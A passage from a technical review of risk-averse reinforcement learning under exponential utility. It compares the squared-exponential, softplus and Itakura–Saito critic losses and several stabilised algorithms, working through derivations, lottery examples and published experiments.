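Murray and colleagues tried this loss for hedging and found it unstable. They point out that a critic can usually reduce it by raising its estimates for both the current and the next state, whatever the reward was. If α = 0.01 and an estimate of 0 is 100 above its target, the loss is about 14,800. Raising both estimates by 500 leaves the error at 100, but the loss falls to 0.67 and the gradient almost vanishes. Only the end of an episode, where the remaining value is known to be zero, brings the estimates back down.

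### The softplus loss

Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed a rule in 2002 that avoids exponentials altogether. It multiplies the ordinary update by 1 + κ when the estimate is too high and by 1 − κ when it is too low, with κ between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives cautious policies, but the values it learns have no exact connection to exponential utility. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two fixed multipliers with a smooth one:

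new V = V − η × 2δ/(1 + exp(−αδ)),

where η is the step size. The multiplier is close to 2 for a large overestimate, 1 when the error is zero, and close to 0 for a large underestimate. An update can therefore never be more than twice the ordinary one. Udovichenko and colleagues name the corresponding loss "softplus", after the function log(1 + exp(αδ)) that appears in it. They attribute its update rule to Mihatsch and Neuneier, but the smooth version is due to Delétang and colleagues.

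The rule settles at the certainty equivalent if targets are normally distributed. To see why, compare a target at V + d with one at V − d. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the first is exp(−2d(V − μ)/σ²) times as likely as the second. Its multiplier is exp(−αd) times as large. The two updates cancel on average when the product of these ratios is 1, so that

V = μ − ασ²/2.

This is the certainty equivalent for normal returns, and it makes every such pair of targets cancel at once.

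For other distributions, the result is approximately right only when α is small. For lottery A, the rule gives 792 when α = 0.001, close to both the correct value of 784 and the mean-variance score of 791. At α = 0.01, it gives 105 instead of the correct 330. Delétang and colleagues tested the rule on 4,000 samples from a standard normal distribution and 4,000 from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2. It found the right values for the normal samples but not for the uniform samples. With α = 4, for example, the correct value for the uniform distribution is about −1.31, but the rule settles at about −1.62.

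A biased value can still produce sensibly cautious behaviour. Delétang and colleagues also trained agents to reach a reward on a windy grid without stepping into water. More risk-averse agents spent less time in the water, although the most risk-averse one sometimes failed to reach the goal.

Under this rule, learning almost stops when the estimate starts far too low. If V is 1,000 below every target and α = 0.01, the multiplier is about 0.0001. Delétang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum multiplier, preferably only for the first few updates.

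### Deriving the Itakura–Saito loss

Squared error is one of many losses that a mean minimises. Let φ be a differentiable, strictly convex function. The Bregman divergence from m to x is the gap at x between φ and its tangent line at m:

d(x, m) = φ(x) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(x − m).

It is zero when x = m and positive otherwise. Now let X be random with mean M. Taking expectations and subtracting gives

E[d(X, m)] − E[d(X, M)] = φ(M) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(M − m) = d(M, m).

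The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only at m = M, so the mean is the best prediction under every Bregman divergence. With φ(x) = x²/2, the divergence is (x − m)²/2, the ordinary squared error. With φ(x) = −log x, it is the Itakura–Saito distance, which engineers have long used in audio processing:

d(x, m) = x/m − log(x/m) − 1.

This distance depends only on the ratio x/m. The ratio is what matters here, because adding a constant to every return multiplies every exponential by the same number. Set x = exp(−αy) and m = exp(−αV). Then x/m = exp(αδ), and dividing by α² gives the Itakura–Saito loss:

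L = (exp(αδ) − αδ − 1)/α².

V now appears only inside δ. When αδ is small, the loss is close to δ²/2.

The minimum can also be checked directly. The gradient of the average loss is

(exp(αV) E[exp(−αy)] − 1)/α,

which is zero only when exp(−αV) = E[exp(−αy)]. Its slope is E[exp(αδ)], which is positive, so this is the only minimum. Taking logarithms and writing out the target gives

V(s) = −(1/α) log E[exp(−α(r + V(s′)))],

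the Bellman equation for the certainty equivalent.

Udovichenko and colleagues prove this for a critic whose targets come from a frozen copy of itself, so training changes V(s) but not V(s′). The proof requires that E[y] and E[exp(−αy)] both exist and that the network be flexible enough to fit each state's value. A less flexible network would have to trade errors in some states against errors in others.

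For a table of values, one gradient step is

new V = V − (η/α)(exp(αδ) − 1).

The step needs only one sampled target, and its average is exactly the gradient of the average loss. This avoids the earlier problem, where the logarithm of a single exponential returned the target and α disappeared. Suppose α = 0.01 and the estimate for lottery A is correct at 330. A payment of 900 raises the estimate by 99.7η, and a payment of 100 lowers it by 897η. The payment of 900 is nine times as likely, so the two movements cancel on average.

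The next table compares the losses by their gradients and by the value that each one gives lottery A.

| Loss | Gradient | Value, α = 0.001 | Value, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | δ | 820 | 820 |
| Squared error between exponentials | exp(−2αV)(exp(αδ) − 1)/α | 784 | 330 |
| Softplus | 2δ/(1 + exp(−αδ)) | 792 | 105 |
| Itakura–Saito | (exp(αδ) − 1)/α | 784 | 330 |

The gradient of the squared-exponential loss is the Itakura–Saito gradient multiplied by exp(−2αV). The two losses therefore move an estimate in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step.

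### One loss, several names

Udovichenko and colleagues credit Murray and colleagues with the first use of the loss, in 2022, and add the derivation from Bregman divergences and a comparison with the alternatives. Murray and colleagues wrote it as exp(αδ)/α − V, which differs only by a constant factor and terms that don't depend on V. They tested it on a trader who has sold call options on $100 of stock and hedges them for 30 days in a simulated market. For 100 random combinations of option and α, they compared the critic's value with the value from running the policy on 10,000 simulated price paths, and found a root-mean-square error of 0.014. The network only had to learn a correction to the portfolio's book value, which probably helped keep prediction errors small.

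The policy loss, exp(−α(r + V(s′)))/α, still grows or shrinks with the level of the values. Udovichenko and colleagues therefore subtract V(s) from r + V(s′) inside the exponential, so that the policy loss also depends only on a difference.

Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) reached the same loss from statistics in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. A quantity is elicitable if it minimises some expected loss, so it can be estimated by regression. The entropic certainty equivalent is elicitable, and the loss they use is α times the Itakura–Saito loss. They use this loss in a Q-learning algorithm for undiscounted problems that eventually end, and prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal values if the prediction errors stay within fixed bounds.

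In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) reverse the sign of δ in the loss, which makes it risk-seeking. They want to estimate the value of good actions from recorded data, where an optimistic average over the recorded actions is useful. They derive the loss by assuming that errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that describes the largest of many random values. They also note that it resembles the Linex loss in econometrics.

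### Tests against known solutions

Udovichenko and colleagues compared the squared-exponential, softplus and Itakura–Saito losses on four problems. The first three have ten steps and are based on the earlier stock-trading problem. For each of these three, they trained a value network and a policy network five times per loss, with different random seeds.

In the first problem, the trader's only reward is the profit from trading. The best holding is constant, so the return is normally distributed and all three losses should be correct. Their root-mean-square distances from the exact value function were about the same.

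The second problem adds a final reward that depends on the square of the total price change, so the return is no longer normal. As expected, the softplus loss didn't learn the right values. The published formulas for this problem contradict each other, however. The main text adds the square as a bonus, while the appendix subtracts it as a penalty. Let x be the price change so far and n the number of steps left. For the penalty, the appendix correctly derives the value

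−x²/2 + n log(1 − ασ²)/(2α),

which exists only if ασ² is below 1. The main text gives the same expression with both signs reversed. That would be right for a risk-seeking trader who receives the bonus, but a risk-averse trader's value is x²/2 + n log(1 + ασ²)/(2α). It is unclear which version the experiment used. The softplus loss would be biased in either case.

In the third problem, the trader has sold a call option and must pay the buyer the amount by which the final price exceeds a fixed level. At α = 10, all five runs with the squared-exponential loss failed, while the Itakura–Saito and softplus losses converged. At small values of α, both approached the known risk-neutral price. At large values, the Itakura–Saito results varied less between runs than the softplus results. Udovichenko and colleagues suspect that some softplus runs got stuck in a local minimum, which is possible because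 that loss isn't convex. The problem has no exact solution for positive α, so although the Itakura–Saito runs gave similar values, the test can't confirm that those values were right.

The squared-exponential failures seem to come from bad estimates or reckless policies early in training, which can produce far larger exponentials than the correct values do. The option position is worth about −0.08, so the correct value of exp(−2αV) is only about 5 at α = 10.

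The fourth problem is a delivery task on a 5 × 5 grid, taken from a study of robust learning by Tobias Enders and colleagues. Items appear at random and disappear if the agent doesn't collect them. The agent can carry one item at a time, and its reward is −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery. Udovichenko and colleagues trained agents with α = 0.1, running the training three times for each loss, and tested them with a different probability of items appearing than in training. The squared-exponential loss destabilised training. The Itakura–Saito and softplus losses performed equally well, so exact values gave no visible advantage in choosing actions.

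These results support replacing the squared-exponential loss. But none of the experiments adds a constant to all the returns, which would isolate the main difference between that loss and the Itakura–Saito loss.

A figure in the same paper plots the losses against δ, which the paper defines as the estimate minus the target. The caption appears to swap overestimation and underestimation, since it describes a positive δ as an underestimate. The curves are correct and show a heavier penalty for overestimates, as a risk-averse loss should.

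### How stable is "stable"?

Udovichenko and colleagues call the Itakura–Saito loss numerically stable, which is fair compared with the squared-exponential loss. The prediction error δ is usually much smaller than the total return, so in many problems exp(αδ) will never overflow.

But prediction errors can become large during training. The tabular update differs only in the scale of its step size from the one that overflowed in Pereira Neto's river-crossing tests, where a single bad estimate could lead to much larger errors.

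The convergence proof by Su and colleagues requires bounds on the prediction errors because the curvature of the loss, exp(αδ), grows without limit for overestimates and approaches zero for underestimates. If an error leaves the permitted range, their algorithm sets the value to minus infinity. This is correct if α is so large that the expected exponential is infinite. But an unlucky run of samples can also push an error out of range, and they leave distinguishing the two cases to later work.

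The gradient remains noisy even when every estimate is correct. At that point exp(αδ) has a mean of 1, and for normal targets its variance is exp(α²σ²) − 1, the same as the relative variance in the sampling problem. This variance depends on the spread σ but no longer on the mean μ. The standard deviation of the gradient is 1.3 times that of ordinary squared error at ασ = 1, and 30 times at ασ = 3.

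The loss doesn't reduce the amount of data needed either. Minimising it over a set of recorded targets gives the same estimate, with the same optimistic bias, as averaging their exponentials and then taking the logarithm.

A common remedy is to clip gradients, or cap their size. Clipping prevents a single sample from ruining the critic, but it also shrinks the large gradients from the worst outcomes, which make the agent cautious. For lottery A at α = 0.01, the gradient at the correct value is about −100 for a payment of 900 and 897 for a payment of 100. With each sample's gradient capped at 200, the estimate settles at about 875, above the average prize of 820, and the agent becomes risk-seeking.

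Udovichenko and colleagues clipped gradients in all their trading and hedging runs. They clipped after averaging over a batch of 1,024 samples, so the average already included common bad outcomes and the bias from clipping was probably small. The bias would matter more for a disaster that happens less than once per batch. They don't report how often clipping took effect, or whether the Itakura–Saito runs would have converged without it.

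Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) report in *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* that the risk-seeking version of the loss can make training collapse, even when the program caps the exponent and divides the loss by the largest exponential in the batch. That division also gives less weight to batches that contain an extreme outcome. In a simple test, they estimated a single number from Gumbel-distributed data. Estimation was quick and accurate when the spread of the data matched 1/|α|, but collapsed when 1/|α| was too small for the spread. The most extreme combination they tried had a spread of 20/|α|, for which the relative variance of the exponential is about 1.4 × 10¹¹, compared with 1 for the matched case. On five simulated robot tasks, the original loss often failed to learn when 1/|α| was small.

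No other choice of loss can avoid this exponential and still be exact. Suppose that a loss depends only on δ, has gradient g(δ), and settles at the certainty equivalent for every distribution of targets. Consider an estimate that is too high by a with probability p and too low by b otherwise. The estimate is correct when

p(exp(αa) − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − exp(−αb)),

and the average gradient must then be zero:

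p g(a) = −(1 − p) g(−b).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

g(a)/(exp(αa) − 1) = g(−b)/(exp(−αb) − 1).

This holds for all positive a and b, so both sides are constant and g(δ) is proportional to exp(αδ) − 1. The Itakura–Saito loss is therefore the only differentiable loss that meets both requirements, apart from a scale factor and an added constant.

Making the gradients smaller also changes the learned value. This happens with the softplus loss and with the loss that Omura and colleagues propose, which keeps only the first few terms of the power series for the exponential. Stopping at the second power gives ordinary squared error, and each further pair of terms brings the loss closer to the original. In their robot tasks, training was stable when the series stopped at the fourth, eighth or twelfth power. With α = 0.01, minimising the risk-averse version of this loss gives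 lottery A a value of about 573 when the series stops at the fourth power and 453 when it stops at the eighth, whereas the correct value is 330.

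## What do other stable algorithms change, and at what cost?

Algorithms that avoid large exponentials tend to lose some of the risk aversion that the exponentials provide. Rescaling and clipping a critic's gradient can make it give too little weight to rare disasters. Two methods that work in logarithms average over random transitions much as a risk-neutral agent would. Only two tabular methods provably converge to the right values, and they still compute the exponentials in full.

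### A critic that outputs log Z

Granados and Pacheco keep the squared error between exponentials but change the critic's output to L = log Z, so the certainty equivalent is −L/α. For a return of 500 at α = 1, Z is exp(−500), which underflows in single precision, while L is −500.

The loss still contains exponentials. Let x = L(s, a) be the estimate and y = −αr + L(s′, a′) its one-step target. The loss is (exp(x) − exp(y))², and its gradient, apart from a factor of 2, is

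exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)) ∇x.

Taking out the larger of exp(x) and exp(y) gives

exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)) = exp(x + max(x, y)) f(x, y),

where f(x, y) is 1 − exp(y − x) if x ≥ y, and exp(x − y) − 1 otherwise. Since f always lies between −1 and 1, only the leading exponential can overflow. Granados and Pacheco subtract a number z from its exponent, which they base on the mini-batch (the random set of past transitions used for one update), and they also clip the exponent.

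With these changes, the critic learned an optimal policy for all four coefficients in the CartPole test, where the direct version had succeeded with only one. CartPole's transitions are deterministic, so the certainty equivalent of a fixed policy is the same for every α. As expected, the learned values divided by −α were close to those of a standard risk-neutral network. The changes therefore fixed the numerical problem, but this test can't show whether the critic measures risk correctly.

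### What normalising and clipping do to the objective

If z were the same in every update, subtracting it would only change the step size. When z depends on the batch, subtracting it can change the value the critic learns. A batch that contains a disaster has a larger exponent and therefore a larger z, so the whole batch gets less weight.

Suppose z is the largest exponent in the batch, and every sample is drawn from lottery A, which pays 900 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise. At α = 0.01, the average gradient is zero at the following values.

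| Batch size | Learned value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 888 |
| 10 | 866 |
| 32 | 368 |
| 100 | 330 |
| Exact certainty equivalent | 330 |

With batches of 10, about 35% contain no payment of 100, and these batches get far too much weight, so the critic's estimate of the lottery's value is above its average of 820. With batches of 100, nearly every batch contains the bad payment and the bias disappears. The bias matters most for disasters too rare to appear in most batches. Clipping the exponent from above has a similar effect, because the worst outcomes have the largest exponents.

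Setting z = 2x separately for each sample would avoid this bias, because z would then depend on the estimate and not on the sampled outcome. The gradient would become 1 − exp(y − x). This is the Itakura–Saito gradient up to a constant factor, and it can also overflow.

Using one z for the whole batch also fails to correct the imbalance between low-value and high-value states that any squared error between exponentials creates. Unless clipping reduces this imbalance, the critic learns almost entirely from the lowest-value states in each batch.

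### Noisy regions for simulated robots

The full algorithm, rsEAC, combines this critic with an actor, a second network that chooses the action. Training adjusts the actor to raise −L/α, which requires no exponentials of returns. The algorithm uses states from its store of past transitions, whereas the exact policy gradient gives extra weight to states common in bad trajectories. It also drops a gradient term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that sufficiently small steps in this approximate gradient direction improve a policy with separate parameters for each state.

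The critic's target multiplies L at the next step by the discount factor, so it corresponds to the nested criterion. The algorithm also trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic estimate in the target, which adds caution that doesn't come from α.

Granados and Pacheco tested rsEAC on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They changed the rewards so that each robot could earn as much by moving left as by moving right. They also added random noise with a mean of zero to the reward in a region on one side. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant.

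Over 10 random seeds, rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions. On all three robots, it outperformed an existing actor-critic that learns the exponential value function directly. Its final performance was similar to that of mean-variance policy iteration, which penalises reward volatility, except on Ant, where rsEAC did better.

These tests are much larger than CartPole and do contain risk, but the risk is easy to handle. The noise is normally distributed, so a mean-variance objective measures it exactly. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, each step in the region reduces the certainty equivalent by 50α, and the robot can avoid this by moving the other way, without lowering its average reward. Even a critic with quite inaccurate values could still lead the robot in the right direction. None of the tests includes a rare, severe loss, the case where normalising and clipping would be most likely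 to cause errors.

Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not fully stabilise the updates in every setting, that α needs tuning for each task, and that their method has no regret guarantee.

### A target from one sampled next state

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, also began with a critic that learns exponentials. With risk-averse coefficients, their agent learned only to stand still. They then replaced the exponential target with one in units of reward.

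Their algorithm adapts soft actor-critic, a method that learns a random policy and gives it a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Without that bonus, the new target for Q(s, a), the value of action a in state s, is

y = r − (1/α) log Σ π(a′|s′) exp(−αγQ(s′, a′)).

The sum runs over the next actions a′, and s′ is the single next state the agent recorded. The agent's policy gives the probabilities π(a′|s′), so the agent can calculate the sum exactly. The critic then reduces the squared error between Q(s, a) and y.

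This target has no average over next states inside the logarithm. The squared error takes that average afterwards, so Q(s, a) settles at E[y], and the critic treats random transitions as a risk-neutral agent would. Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting or immediate reward, and the agent has a 10% chance of an outcome worth −3 and otherwise gets 0. If the chance comes from its own random choice of action, the target is

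−log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(3)) ≈ −1.07.

If the environment instead sends the agent to a bad state 10% of the time, the critic learns −0.3, the plain average.

The target therefore captures only the risk from the agent's own random actions, which disappears as the policy becomes deterministic. In the main experiments, Enders and colleagues set the bonus for varied actions to zero after 800,000 of the 2 million training steps, so nothing in the objective then encouraged random actions. They acknowledge that a sample average inside the logarithm is biased, and justify the target by its performance. Their proof that policy updates improve the objective assumes that α is small enough for E[exp(−αX)] to be close to exp(−αE[X]), an approximation that reduces the certainty equivalent to the mean.

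The target can also still overflow. Enders and colleagues try to stabilise the logarithm by subtracting the highest next-action value before taking exponentials. This is the right shift for a risk-seeking agent, but for a risk-averse one it makes each exponent αγ times the gap between the highest action value and that action's value, which is never negative. Subtracting the lowest action value would keep every exponent at or below zero. The mistake may have had little effect in their experiments, because they divided rewards by the rewards' standard deviation, which would have kept the gaps moderate.

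### Robustness on the delivery grid

Enders and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 5 × 5 delivery grid that Udovichenko and colleagues later reused. They trained the agent on one pattern of item locations and tested it on that pattern and 11 others. They measured each agent's improvement over a greedy rule that always goes for the most profitable reachable item, as a percentage of the improvement achieved by a risk-neutral agent trained on the test pattern.

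| Training method | Score on the 11 new patterns |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20% |
| Risk-averse, best setting (α = 2) | 53% |
| Permanent bonus for varied actions, best setting | 60% |
| At least 40% of training items placed at random | about 60–80% |

The risk-averse agent also did better than the risk-neutral one on the training pattern, unless α was too large. The permanent bonus lowered performance there. In a weighted average of the two scores, the risk-averse algorithm beats the bonus if the training pattern gets at least 37% of the weight. Placing items at random gave the most robust policies, but it requires a training environment that the designer can alter.

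Training became less reliable as α grew. At larger α, only some seeds converged to a good policy, and at the largest values performance collapsed. The table omits failed runs because Enders and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds and tested only the model with the best validation score.

The improvement is substantial, but it isn't good evidence for the robustness guarantee of exponential utility. That guarantee concerns errors in the transition probabilities. Item locations affect the agent through the transitions, and the target averages away the risk in those transitions. The improvement may instead arise because, while the policy is still random, the target favours states in which a wrong move does little harm. Enders and colleagues suggest that penalising variance helps training converge to a better policy.

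### Two estimates that learn at different speeds

A critic needs to average the exponentials before taking the logarithm. Thoppe and colleagues do this with two tables. The first, G, estimates the expected exponential for each state–action pair, and the second, Q, stores values in units of reward. After each transition, the algorithm updates G for the pair just visited:

new G(s, a) = G(s, a) + η_fast [exp(−α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))) − G(s, a)],

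where the maximum is over next actions. It then updates Q for every pair:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η_slow [−(1/α) log G(s, a) − Q(s, a)].

The ratio η_slow/η_fast shrinks to zero during training, so Q eventually changes slowly enough for G to average many exponentials computed from nearly the same Q. The logarithm then acts on an accurate average.

Thoppe and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm with one table, X = exp(−αQ), and one step size:

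new X(s, a) = X(s, a) + η [exp(−αr) (min X(s′, a′))^γ − X(s, a)].

This update works with single samples because the target contains no logarithm of an expectation. It is the same update Pereira Neto used in the river-crossing test, once converted to units of reward. It also needs less computation, since each transition changes one entry instead of the whole Q table.

Both algorithms converge with probability 1 to the optimal values of the nested criterion. The proofs require the agent to keep visiting every state–action pair and the step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate. However, the optimal policy for the nested criterion can differ from the best policy for the total discounted return.

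Thoppe and colleagues proved a general convergence rate only for the two-table method, and only when the agent draws state–action pairs independently. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to experience from one continuing trajectory. After n updates, the expected error of either method is at most a constant times 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The one-table method reaches this rate without problem-specific step sizes if the agent averages all its past tables and each state has a unique best action. The two-table method needs no averaging.

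For the one-table method, the constant in the bound grows at least as fast as exp(2αr/(1 − γ)), where r is the largest absolute reward, so it can be enormous. For r = 1, this is the same exponential factor as in Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but the 1/√n rate alone doesn't imply fast learning.

### The exponentials are still there

G and X contain exponentials of whole returns, so neither algorithm prevents overflow. Naskar and colleagues tested both on a 4 × 12 cliff grid with a reward of −1 per step, −30 for a fall and γ = 0.9. In their more risk-averse setting, α was about 11.1. A single fall then produces a target of at least exp(333), or about 10¹⁴⁵, which fits in double precision but overflows single precision.

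A program could avoid the problem by storing log G or log X and applying the log-sum-exp shift, as with Pereira Neto's update. Naskar and colleagues leave neural networks and other kinds of function approximation to future work.

In their test, the agent slipped with probability 0.02 in the row beside the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row. Over 10 seeds, risk-neutral Q-learning preferred the short route beside the cliff. Both algorithms preferred safer routes at α = 11.1, and the one-table method varied less between seeds. At α = 0.00011, the one-table method behaved much like risk-neutral learning.

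These two settings are close to the extremes of the criterion. At α = 11.1, a 2% chance of falling is worth at most 0.35 more than a certain fall, so the agent is almost a worst-case planner. The experiment doesn't show whether either method learns accurate values at a moderate α, where probabilities matter more.

The test also barely separates the two learning speeds. The step sizes were (n + 1)^(−0.51) for G and (n + 1)^(−0.52) for Q. Even after 500,000 steps, the maximum possible in 500 episodes, Q's step size was 88% of G's.

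### Replacing the logarithm with a bound

Jonnalagadda and colleagues remove the exponential with the dual form of the certainty equivalent. Let N′ be the value of the next state, p the true distribution of next states and q any model of them. Then

C(N′) ≤ E_q[N′] + KL(q, p)/α.

The two sides are equal only when q is the pessimistic distribution q*, which is proportional to p(s′) exp(−αN′). The right-hand side contains no exponential of a return, so a critic can use it as a target without overflow.

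However, the agent doesn't know p, so it can't calculate the KL penalty. Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the penalty with −log q(s′), where s′ is the observed next state. They also train q to predict the next state as well as possible, which moves q towards p instead of q*.

Suppose q has become equal to p. Then E_q[N′] is the plain average, and the average of −log q(s′) is the entropy of the transition,

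H = −Σ p(s′) log p(s′),

which is zero if the next state is certain and larger the less predictable it is. The critic's average target is therefore

r + γH/α + γE[N′].

This is ordinary risk-neutral learning with an extra reward for unpredictable transitions. Jonnalagadda and colleagues derive the entropy term but describe it as a penalty on noisy states. It is a penalty in the critic's units, where values are multiplied by −α. Their actor divides by −α before comparing policies, so the term becomes a bonus for a risk-averse agent.

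If lottery A's prizes are the values of two next states, H is about 0.325. Without discounting, the critic's values are as follows.

| | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact certainty equivalent | 784 | 330 |
| Value with the entropy bonus | 1,145 | 853 |

At α = 0.001, the critic's value for the lottery is above the top prize of 900. The bonus grows as α shrinks, although a smaller α should bring the value closer to the average of 820. The bonus also rewards randomness that has no consequences. At α = 0.01, moving at random to one of four equally good states adds log(4)/0.01, or about 139. While q is inaccurate, the bonus is larger by KL(p, q)/α before discounting, so the agent also gains from transitions that its model predicts badly.

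In this limit the critic has no aversion to losses, and α only sets the size of the entropy bonus. Jonnalagadda and colleagues call the resulting bias irreducible because neither more data nor a better model removes it. It vanishes when transitions are deterministic, but then there is no transition risk to measure. They also prove that the critic's parameters converge to the minimum of its loss function, which can be far from the certainty equivalent.

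### Do the experiments show risk aversion?

The algorithm still behaved differently at different values of α. On a cliff problem with deterministic transitions, Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that the risk-averse agent took 17 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over five seeds, while the risk-seeking agent took 15 steps every time. An entropy bonus could contribute to this difference, because a random policy makes the next state unpredictable even when the environment is deterministic. But an exponential-utility version of Q-learning, which has no such bonus, also produced longer and more variable routes when it was risk-averse.

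In the share portfolio test, all three risk-averse settings made money, while the risk-neutral setting (α = 0) lost 90%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion, because the algorithm uses a separate update at α = 0, with no transition model or entropy term. Without that change, a small α should behave almost like α = 0. A competing method that learns the distribution of returns and optimises CVaR returned 47% with a largest fall of 19%, both better than the chosen setting of α = 0.01.

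Jonnalagadda and colleagues also simulated insulin control for a patient with type 1 diabetes, where the agent observed only blood glucose. With α = 0.01 the agent kept glucose stable, while a risk-neutral soft actor-critic drove it to a fatally low level. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so α alone may not explain the difference.

### Learning the pessimistic model

The variational bound would preserve risk aversion if q moved towards q* instead of p. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Alonso Granados, Reza Ebrahimi and Jason Pacheco, 2025) takes a model-based variational approach. Granados and Pacheco group it with methods that resemble expectation-maximisation, which alternates between fitting a distribution and improving the parameters of interest. Here, the agent would fit q for the current policy and then improve the policy under q.

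For a risk-seeking agent, fitting q and improving the policy both increase the same objective. For a risk-averse agent, fitting q lowers the objective while improving the policy raises it, so alternating between them may not produce steady progress. The agent also needs an estimate of p to calculate the KL penalty.

The table compares the algorithms with published tests described above.

| Method | Exponential still computed | Bias | Largest test |
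|---|---|---|---|
| Log-domain critic: Granados and Pacheco | Normalised and clipped, in the gradient | Can underweight rare disasters | Three simulated robots, 10 seeds |
| One-next-state target: Enders and colleagues | Of gaps between action values | Ignores the risk in transitions | 5 × 5 delivery grid, 12 item patterns, 3 seeds |
| Two tables: Thoppe and colleagues | Of whole returns, in G | None in the limit, for the nested criterion | 4 × 12 cliff grid, 10 seeds |
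| One table: Thoppe and colleagues | Of whole returns, in X | None in the limit, for the nested criterion | 4 × 12 cliff grid, 10 seeds |
| Variational bound: Jonnalagadda and colleagues | None of returns | Averages over transitions and rewards unpredictability | Simulated robots and share portfolios, 5 seeds |
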